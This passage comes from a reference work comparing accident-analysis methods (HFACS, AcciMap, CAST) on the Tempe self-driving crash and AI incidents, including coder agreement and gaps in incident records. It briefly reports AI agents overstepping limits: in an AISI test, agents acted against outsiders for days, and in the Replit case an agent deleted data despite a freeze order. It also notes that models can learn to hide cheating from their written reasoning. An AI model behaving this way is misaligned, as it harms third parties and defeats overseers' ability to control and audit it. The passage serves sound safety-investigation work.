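Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using a risk classification system. The system could act, because its scores influenced decisions about families. But it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards in its goal. A constraint against penalising a family on an unverified score would have required a working route of appeal. Dobbe wrote this short diagnosis, which is not a full CAST, while the official investigation was still under way.

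In a CAST analysis, the investigator sets out the levels of the system, identifies the accident and the hazards behind it, and draws the control structure, with control actions running down and feedback running up. The investigator then looks for three kinds of flaw at each level. A controller may not have enforced a constraint, perhaps because nobody had identified the hazard. A correct command may have arrived late or not at all. Feedback may have been missing, late or wrong. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, describes CAST as deliberately blame-free, because it is meant to explain why and how an accident happened instead of who caused it. An investigator would ask why each decision made sense to the people who made it, given what they knew.

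The following outline for the Tempe crash is original to this reference and uses the NTSB's final findings.

| Controller | Process it controlled | Inadequate control | Inadequate feedback or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car | Held back braking for one second | Lost the evidence of sideways movement at each change of class |
| Operator | The car, by taking over | Did not take over in time | Was not watching the road, and got no alert when the delay began |
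| Uber's supervisors | The operators | Enforced the phone ban inconsistently | Seldom watched the recordings |
| Uber's management | The test programme | Removed the second operator and Volvo's braking system | Did not assess the combined effect on safety |
| Arizona | Companies testing on its roads | Required no application or safety plan | Had no plan from which to learn about Uber's safeguards |

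Stanton concluded from his CAST analysis that the failures lay mainly in control rather than feedback. The table suggests otherwise, since it shows poor feedback at every level. Stanton worked from the preliminary report, which contained much less about the tracking history, the recordings and Uber's safety management. A CAST analysis depends heavily on such internal detail.

Stanton's analysis also recorded that Volvo had let Uber disable Volvo's braking system, which his HFACS table omits. But it treated the police's failure to stop a pedestrian who had taken drugs as another control failure, although no test programme could sensibly rely on the police to do that. An analyst can keep adding to a control structure until it includes safeguards that matter only in hindsight, so an investigator needs a reason for every constraint, just as a coder needs one for every supervision code.

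### Stanton's comparison of eight methods

Stanton analysed the crash in eight ways to advise a British trial of road collision investigation. Besides AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP-CAST, he used these five methods:

- Fault tree analysis works back from the accident through combinations of causes.
- Bow-tie analysis shows the causes of a hazardous event on one side and its consequences on the other.
- Sequential timed event plotting (STEP) sets out each actor's actions on a timeline.
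- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how normal variations in different functions combine.
- Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) traces failures through networks of tasks, people and information.

Three human factors specialists, including Stanton himself, judged the methods on four sets of criteria: the levels of the system each method addresses, seven principles of how accidents happen, the method's quality, and its practicality. The table gives some of the results for the three methods most relevant here.

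| Criterion | AcciMap | HFACS | STAMP-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| System levels covered, out of six | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Accident principles covered, out of seven | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | Medium | Not applicable |
| Built-in classification of causes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity | Low | Low | High |
| Ease of tracing influences | High | Medium | Medium |
| Time to apply | Low | Medium | High |
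| Training needed | Low | Low | Medium |
| Evidence of practical impact | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Stanton recommended AcciMap, together with the Actor Map. Fault tree analysis did as well on method quality and had better evidence of reliability, but it doesn't cover government or regulators.

The comparison's design somewhat favours AcciMap. The six levels and the seven principles come from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and Stanton acknowledges that AcciMap's good score on the principles is unsurprising. The specialists also based their ratings on their own expertise and a single crash. However, AcciMap also did best on the practical criteria, which don't depend on Rasmussen's theory.

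The principle AcciMap failed to cover is that systems drift gradually from safe to unsafe under economic and other pressures. This describes Uber's test programme quite well, since the company went from two operators to one as testing seemed to go smoothly. A single diagram can't easily show such a change over time. Stanton suggests adding causal loop diagrams, which show how changes reinforce or counteract one another.

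*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), an earlier comparison, made a similar recommendation. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter had separate analysts apply AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to the 2008 drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk through New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. The three analyses differed significantly, though some of the difference may have come from the analysts and not the methods. Salmon and colleagues recommended AcciMap, but with lists of failure types specific to each field, which would give it one of the main advantages of HFACS.

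### Accidents in which every part works

Critics from systems theory object to the search for a chain of events, a deeper problem than missing levels. Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that investigators who look for such a chain tend to isolate technical faults and operator errors and overlook what made them possible. Kroll and colleagues add that safety is an emergent property, which arises from how parts interact and can't be judged from any single part. Scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness describe only the model, so good scores can't establish that the system using it is safe.

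Predictive policing provides a test of this objection. Dobbe describes how biased policing leads to more arrests in some districts and a model retrained on those arrests can then reinforce the bias. The invented example below omits the initial bias so that every part of the system works as intended.

Suppose a police force has 100 patrols, split evenly between two districts with equal crime. In the first month, officers happen to record 52 offences in the north and 48 in the south. Each month, software forecasts which district will have more recorded offences, and the force moves ten patrols there. If each patrol records one offence a month, the north accounts for 60 of the next 100 recorded offences, then 70, then 80. Every forecast has come true and officers have recorded only real offences, although crime is still equal in the two districts.

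A coder using HFACS would struggle to find an unsafe act in any of these months. They could still choose "organisational process", because the force never checked whether its patrols were affecting its data. That code would be correct, but it also covers Uber's poor planning and AISI's outdated judgement about internet access. It wouldn't describe the loop or show how to break it.

An analyst using CAST would ask what model of the process the force was using. The force treated recorded offences as a measure of crime, but they also depended on the number of patrols. The missing feedback is offences per patrol, which stays at one in both districts after the first month. The software should therefore adjust for where the patrols were.

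Failure-based methods can partly account for this example, because the software arguably failed by predicting records instead of crime. But someone has to notice that difference before calling it a fault, and drawing the loop makes them more likely to notice it. HFACS can record the finding but gives little help in reaching it.

The problem also occurs outside social data. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe a fault called "bursting" in early adaptive controllers, which adjusted their own settings as they ran. While a plant was stable, its signals varied too little for the controller to estimate the settings correctly, so the settings drifted. Eventually the plant began to oscillate, which gave the controller enough information to correct itself. The plant then became stable again, so an engineer who inspected the equipment afterwards might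 find nothing broken.

### The case for keeping HFACS

In the Swiss cheese model, Reason traced latent conditions to people's decisions, including sound ones. Kroll and colleagues therefore misdescribe the model in the part of their objection that says it treats failure as random. Two sensible decisions that are dangerous in combination fit Reason's account reasonably well.

A coder also does not have to read the four levels as a chain. In the Tempe recoding, software faults and an inattentive operator both contributed, but neither caused the other. However, the Department of Defense procedure encourages a linear reading because it starts from the sequence of events.

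The better argument for HFACS is that analysts can count its codes across hundreds of accidents. Analysts word AcciMaps freely, so two of them may describe the same lack of a standard in terms that a database would not match. Stanton accepts this and calls for a classification scheme for AcciMaps, which researchers have already developed for heavy goods vehicle crashes. With such a scheme, analysts could count causes across AcciMaps too, but they would be choosing from a fixed list, as they do with HFACS.

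In Stanton's ratings, HFACS takes less time than CAST but more than AcciMap, so saving time is not a strong reason to prefer HFACS to the other two. All three may take too long for routine use. Stanton concedes that it would be impractical to draw AcciMaps for all of the roughly 1,700 people killed on British roads each year, and proposes keeping them for crashes with several deaths and for types of crash that keep recurring.

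Investigators can also combine the approaches. *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents* joins STAMP to HFACS. For AI incidents, an organisation could code every case briefly to see which problems recur, and reserve control-structure analysis for the few cases with good records to see how those problems arise.

### Swiss cheese redrawn for automated driving

Another option is to keep the Swiss cheese model and change its slices. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Safety Failures in Autonomous Driving* (Rahardjo, Winnyarto and colleagues, 2026) uses five: governance and policy, perception, planning and decision-making, control and actuation, and the human-machine interface. It combines these with SHELL, an older model of how a person interacts with software, hardware, the environment and other people.

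The new layers separate technical faults that HFACS groups together. In the Tempe crash, the misclassification would belong to the perception layer. The discarded tracking history, the missing goal for pedestrians and the rules that held back braking would belong to the planning layer. The disabled Volvo system would belong to the control layer, and Arizona's weak oversight to the governance layer. An engineer would learn much more from these entries than from six entries labelled "technological environment".

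In a Swiss cheese model of a self-driving car, perception, planning and control are layers of defence, but they are also stages of one process. A mistake in perception passes straight into planning, so the holes in these slices are not independent. SHELL has a different limitation, because it covers only interactions that involve a person. None of its four interfaces describes how Uber's classifier and path predictor interacted badly with each other while the operator was looking elsewhere.

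The cases came from crash reports that companies had to file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration between October 2024 and October 2025, supplemented by official investigations. The researchers first assigned each failure to a layer and then to a SHELL interface. They found recurring combinations, such as an easily missed alert together with a badly calibrated sensor or a poor handover to the driver. The framework can therefore describe real crashes, and the findings suggest combinations that investigators should look for.

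It doesn't show how common those combinations are. In describing their method, Rahardjo and colleagues give neither the number of crashes coded nor any measure of agreement between coders, and they call for quantitative validation. Their conclusion that failures are mainly socio-technical, and not purely technological, is also partly a result of how they selected reports. They included only reports that described human involvement, and excluded purely mechanical failures unrelated to automation.

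The paper also infers from rising crash reports that automation has not sufficiently reduced the frequency of crashes. Rising crash totals can't support that inference without figures for how far the vehicles drove. If the number of automated cars doubled and crashes rose by half, the average car would crash less often.

### CAST and AcciMap for other AI incidents

As of December 2026, the Tempe crash appears to be the only AI incident with a published AcciMap or full CAST analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends CAST for investigating serious incidents, but its examples of past use are post-launch failures at NASA, the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. According to the paper, a developer that had already done an STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, could start a CAST investigation quickly because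 both use the same control structure.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. As examples of work on single incidents, it cites fault trees for which language models suggest possible causes, and the scheme by Ezell and colleagues. One reason so little has been done is probably that analysts lack access to details of the systems involved. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which classifies failures from public incident reports, notes that such data don't allow analysts to examine a system's components, functions or control actions, all of which a CAST analysis needs.

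The July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute would be a good candidate for a CAST analysis, because the institute and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts. In CAST terms, the lack of live monitoring was missing feedback, the outdated judgement about internet access was a faulty process model, and Anthropic's loose conditions for outside testers were a missing control action between the two organisations. An investigator could learn this much from the public record, but would need Anthropic's training data and further experiments to establish why Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of the simulation.

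## Whether coders agree and whether incident records hold enough evidence

Analysts can count accident causes only if different coders give the same cause the same code. Researchers have tested whether coders agree when they use HFACS, with mixed results. Even then, coders can agree on the wrong code if they rely on the same inaccurate news story.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of causes to which two coders give the same code. It can be high by chance when one category is very common. Suppose two coders sort 100 causes into errors and violations, and each labels 90 as errors and 10 as violations. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 causes (81 errors and one violation). Agreeing on 86 is therefore only about four more than expected by chance.

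A statistic called kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that works for any number of coders. Under one common standard, researchers accept an alpha of 0.80 or more, treat 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative and reject anything lower.

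### Agreement among trained coders

The most detailed figures come from Ergai's 2013 dissertation, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, which became a journal article with the same title (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). After a two-day HFACS workshop, 125 safety professionals coded 95 causes from real accident reports, five for each of the 19 categories. They chose the same level about 85 per cent of the time (alpha 0.79) and the same category about 69 per cent of the time (alpha 0.67).

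| Level | Alpha for the level | Alpha for each category |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | Routine violation 0.76, perceptual error 0.72, exceptional violation 0.63, skill-based error 0.56, decision error 0.46 |
| Preconditions | 0.80 | Physical environment 0.82, crew resource management 0.78, physical or mental limitations 0.73, personal readiness 0.73, adverse mental state 0.68, technological environment 0.65, adverse physiological state 0.63 |
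| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | Failure to correct a known problem 0.82, supervisory violation 0.53, inadequate supervision 0.51, planned inappropriate operations 0.49 |
| Organisational influences | 0.80 | Organisational climate 0.80, organisational process 0.69, resource management 0.62 |

Agreement falls below 0.67 for nine of the 19 categories. Coders often confused skill-based errors with decision errors, and sometimes disagreed about the HFACS level too. For one statement, 40 per cent of coders chose decision error, 22 per cent supervisory violation and 14 per cent exceptional violation. When 59 of the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, they matched their own earlier coding on only about 63 per cent of decision errors.

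These results make some of the codes for the Tempe crash look less reliable. The recoding moved Uber's use of a lone operator from "inadequate supervision" to "planned inappropriate operations", and both are among the three categories with the lowest agreement. The definitions support this change, but many trained coders would probably not make it.

The test was also easier than real coding in two ways. The coders received causes that someone had already picked out of the reports, so they could not disagree about what the causes were. Every category also had the same number of causes. In contrast, Ergai's review of earlier research found that skill-based errors were the most common unsafe act in most industries, with decision errors often second. Coders agree poorly on both types of error, so agreement across a real database could be lower than 0.67.

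Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who created HFACS, co-wrote the 2016 article, and Shappell was also one of Ergai's two advisers. The article's abstract describes the scheme as reliable, while the dissertation gives a more qualified assessment and identifies five categories that need work.

Other researchers have found much lower agreement. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) tested two groups in Australian military air traffic control. According to Ergai, four controllers and three human factors specialists taught themselves HFACS from a workbook and coded causes from 14 incident reports. Agreement on the category was 36 per cent for the controllers and 35 per cent for the specialists. At the broader level of the scheme, it was 65 per cent for the controllers and 56 per cent for the specialists.

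The difference in training may explain much of the gap between these results and Ergai's. But a small organisation that adopts HFACS is more likely to resemble Olsen's groups than a workshop run for safety professionals. The small number of cases is a weakness of this research. There were even fewer in an earlier study by Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in which 11 Australian air force controllers coded two incident reports using a version of HFACS adapted for the Australian military.

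### The dispute over the reliability of HFACS

*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014. It concluded that most reported acceptable reliability, and that coders agreed more when they had more training and stayed close to the original scheme.

Bruce Burnham of the US Air Force Safety Center disputed this in a letter to the journal. Burnham (2017) argued that eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability, and that five of the other six had found HFACS unreliable. The review had listed three of those five as finding it reliable. All three tested the Department of Defense version, and overall agreement among their coders was acceptable mainly because the coders agreed on which detailed codes plainly did not apply.

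Two coders can have high percentage agreement without agreeing on any cause. The version in those studies had 147 nano-codes. If each coder chooses five and they have none in common, they disagree on ten codes and agree on rejecting the other 137, which gives 93 per cent agreement.

In the first of the three studies, O'Connor's *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense...* (2008), 123 students at a naval aviation safety school coded two accident scenarios. Ergai reports agreement of 53 to 99 per cent on the categories but only 24 to 43 per cent on the nano-codes. Unlike real investigators, these students worked alone from short accounts. For *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2011), O'Connor and Walker therefore divided 204 students into 30 simulated investigation boards and gave them evidence to work through together.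 According to Burnham, agreement on individual causes was still unacceptable.

In a reply printed with the letter, Shappell argued that nano-codes were added by a particular organisation and are not part of HFACS. He thought it wiser to cut the number of codes than to abandon the scheme. Burnham had reported that the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the Department of Defense version was unreliable. Version 8.0 has since reduced the list to about a hundred nano-codes.

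How well coders agree depends on how detailed the codes are. With HFACS, they agree fairly well on the four levels, less well on the 19 categories and poorly on the nano-codes. Engineers adapting HFACS to AI need more detail than the categories give, since "technological environment" alone covered six different software and braking faults in the Tempe crash, but finer codes will probably reduce agreement. An organisation could store both, using the broad category for counting and the detailed code as a lead for engineers.

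Some disagreement will remain even with better definitions, because some causes belong at several levels. Lv and colleagues list overlap between the individual, supervisory and organisational levels as a threat to consistent coding. For example, the open internet connection in AISI's July 2026 test was a precondition, a supervisory decision and an organisational process. Coders who each chose a different one would appear to disagree even if they accepted the same account of what happened. Lv and colleagues also note that HFACS does not weight causes, so a minor factor counts as much as a decisive one.

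### Agreement on AI incidents

The HFACS studies above used cases from aviation and other established industries, so their figures do not show how well coders would agree on AI incidents. The two codings of the Tempe crash do not test this either. They agree on the category of nine of Stanton's twelve entries, but the second coder started from Stanton's table and had better evidence.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement on AI incidents under a different scheme. Two of their researchers independently coded 139 of the 695 incidents. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the 12 failure modes and was 0.95 for whether the agent had low or high autonomy. These are good results, probably in part because the failure modes describe observable events. However, the same two people had developed the categories over more than sixteen rounds of revision, so coders who knew only the written definitions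 would probably agree less often.

HFACS requires coders to infer more, and the public accounts of the Replit deletion leave unclear whether it was an error or a violation. Some disagreement between coders would then come from missing evidence, so training the coders would not remove it.

### What public records leave out

People who maintain AI incident databases work mostly from news reports, whereas investigators at an agency such as the NTSB can interview staff, collect documents and examine equipment. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their incidents from news articles, which rarely include logs or details of the system.

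Annotators for the AI Incident Database have tried to fill some of the gaps in incident records with expert judgement. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a method for labelling each system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. The annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and link it to the passage that supports it. In the first 41 incidents, 49 per cent of the labels were "known".

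That figure probably overstates how much was known about causes, because a system's goal is nearly always clear from the news. Each incident had on average 1.2 labels for goals, 2.4 for technology and 3.8 for causes. If all the goals were known, only about 39 per cent of the technology and cause labels were. Annotators also consult the labels of similar past incidents when technical details are missing. Doing so is reasonable for forming a hypothesis, but an early mistake can spread to later incidents and start to look like a pattern.

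Wang and colleagues found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC, another public repository, records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who was harmed. The researchers had to work out the level of autonomy from the source reports, and could separate only two broad bands. Even with only two bands, they found that the agent had high autonomy in 54 of the 60 incidents in which people saw the failure but had no real chance to stop it.

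The repositories also miss many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. The public record probably has too many severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press, and too few failures that companies caught internally. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their own search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two repositories. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

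### How missing evidence becomes a false finding

None of the fields that Wang and colleagues want to add would show what managers knew or decided. News reports often omit this too, and an analyst who takes the omission to mean that management played no part will conclude that management rarely contributes to incidents. In the invented example below, management decisions contributed to 60 of 100 incidents, but only 15 news reports mention management.

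| What the news reports contain | Incidents | Management contributed | Management codes assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about management | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing about management | 85 | 51 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 9 |

The database would show management causes in 9 per cent of incidents when the true figure is 60 per cent. Even if the coders agreed perfectly, this error would remain, because they would all leave the same 85 entries blank.

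The remedy is to record "found", "ruled out" or "unknown" for each HFACS level. The analyst could then report nine incidents with a management cause, six without and 85 unknown, so the true share is between 9 and 94 per cent. That range is too wide to be useful, but it accurately reflects how much evidence is missing. Using only the 15 documented cases would give the right answer here, 60 per cent, because the example assumes that they are typical. In practice, journalists are more likely to investigate management when they already suspect a scandal, so documented cases may overstate how often management is a cause.

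Professional investigators face a milder form of the same problem. Ergai found that accident reports often contain little about supervision and organisation, so most HFACS studies find few causes at those levels. A study of Norwegian offshore accidents found the opposite, with organisational factors in 74 per cent of accidents and unsafe acts in only 4 per cent. The oil industry may differ from aviation, or its investigators may have asked different questions, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

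### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that could establish why an agent caused harm. The last column below applies their list to the Replit deletion.

| Information | What it includes | What it could settle in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside material the model read, its written reasoning and actions, and the inputs and outputs of filters and other scaffolding | Whether the freeze order was still in the input when the agent deleted the data |
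| System documentation and access | The exact model version and settings, change logs, and a way to run the same version again | Whether the agent deletes the data again when investigators restore its input |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before and after use | Whether the database queries came back empty because of a fault, and how the agent could reach live data |

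They do not expect companies to publish all of this. An incident report would include the model version, basic facts about the tools, and logs with sensitive details removed. Developers would keep the complete records and show them to investigators on request.

Such records may not be kept for long. In 2025, Anthropic by default kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. These limits protect privacy, but the evidence may be gone before anyone notices the harm. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a set period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and keeping logs for longer when an agent does risky work such as making purchases.

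A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence, and training can make it less complete. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it can learn to cheat without writing about it. A written plan to get around a rule is therefore a good lead for an investigator, but a model may have had such a plan without writing it down.

Even complete logs would leave the upper half of HFACS largely empty, because they record what the agent did but not who approved its access or ignored a warning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that organisations also keep records of design changes after release, the risks they had assumed, their documented safeguards, and the routes for approving decisions or raising concerns. In the AISI case, such records could show when staff last reviewed the risk of open internet access and who was responsible for that review.

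### Event recorders for robots

Robots raise the same problem. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) propose fitting every robot with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would store time-stamped records of the robot's sensor data, motor commands and high-level software decisions.

The paper illustrates the idea with an invented accident. An elderly woman named Rose falls at home, and her care robot fails to call for help. The recorder shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's central hub, which it needed to detect falls. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but the problem continued. Some of its sensor data were also wrong.

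The recorder's data could not show why the sensors were faulty. Investigators learned the probable reason from a cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week because the retirement complex required it. In HFACS terms, the recorder provided evidence about the technological environment, and an interview revealed the organisational process behind it. The case is fictional, so it illustrates how an investigation might work but can't establish how often recorders would help. It does suggest that a recorder cannot replace interviews. Winfield and colleagues add that aviation investigators keep safety inquiries separate from blame and discipline so that staff will speak openly.

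A recorder for AI agents would also need to keep data for longer than aircraft and car recorders do. Aircraft recorders keep the latest 17 to 25 hours, and car recorders may keep as little as 30 seconds. AISI's agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before staff noticed, so even a 25-hour recorder would have overwritten the earliest actions.

### What EU rules ask about causes

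Regulators can require evidence that journalists cannot obtain. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Ezell and colleagues quote it, commits companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, as far as they can reconstruct it, and to provide a root cause analysis covering the system's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

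The European Commission has since published a reporting template for serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, published in July 2026, the template first calls for a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The paper mentions no required method, such as HFACS or CAST. By contrast, the OECD's reporting framework includes a question from the start about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as over-reliance, misuse and human error.

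Asking for a provisional cause first is sensible, because a full investigation can be slow. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its final report on the Tempe crash, while the separate reporting rules in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allow between two and 15 days for notification, depending on the harm. But free-text answers are hard to compare. As the dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent shows, one company might attribute an outage to "user error" and another might attribute the same kind of outage to "excessive permissions". A regulator who wanted to count causes would have to code the answers afterwards, and coders would disagree about some of them.

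The Act's definition of a serious incident also mainly covers harm that has already happened. EchoLeak and the AISI test would probably fall outside it, because nobody found that either had caused real-world harm. Yet the AISI test is among the best-documented AI cases, and investigators have learned more about supervision from it than from most incidents that did cause harm.
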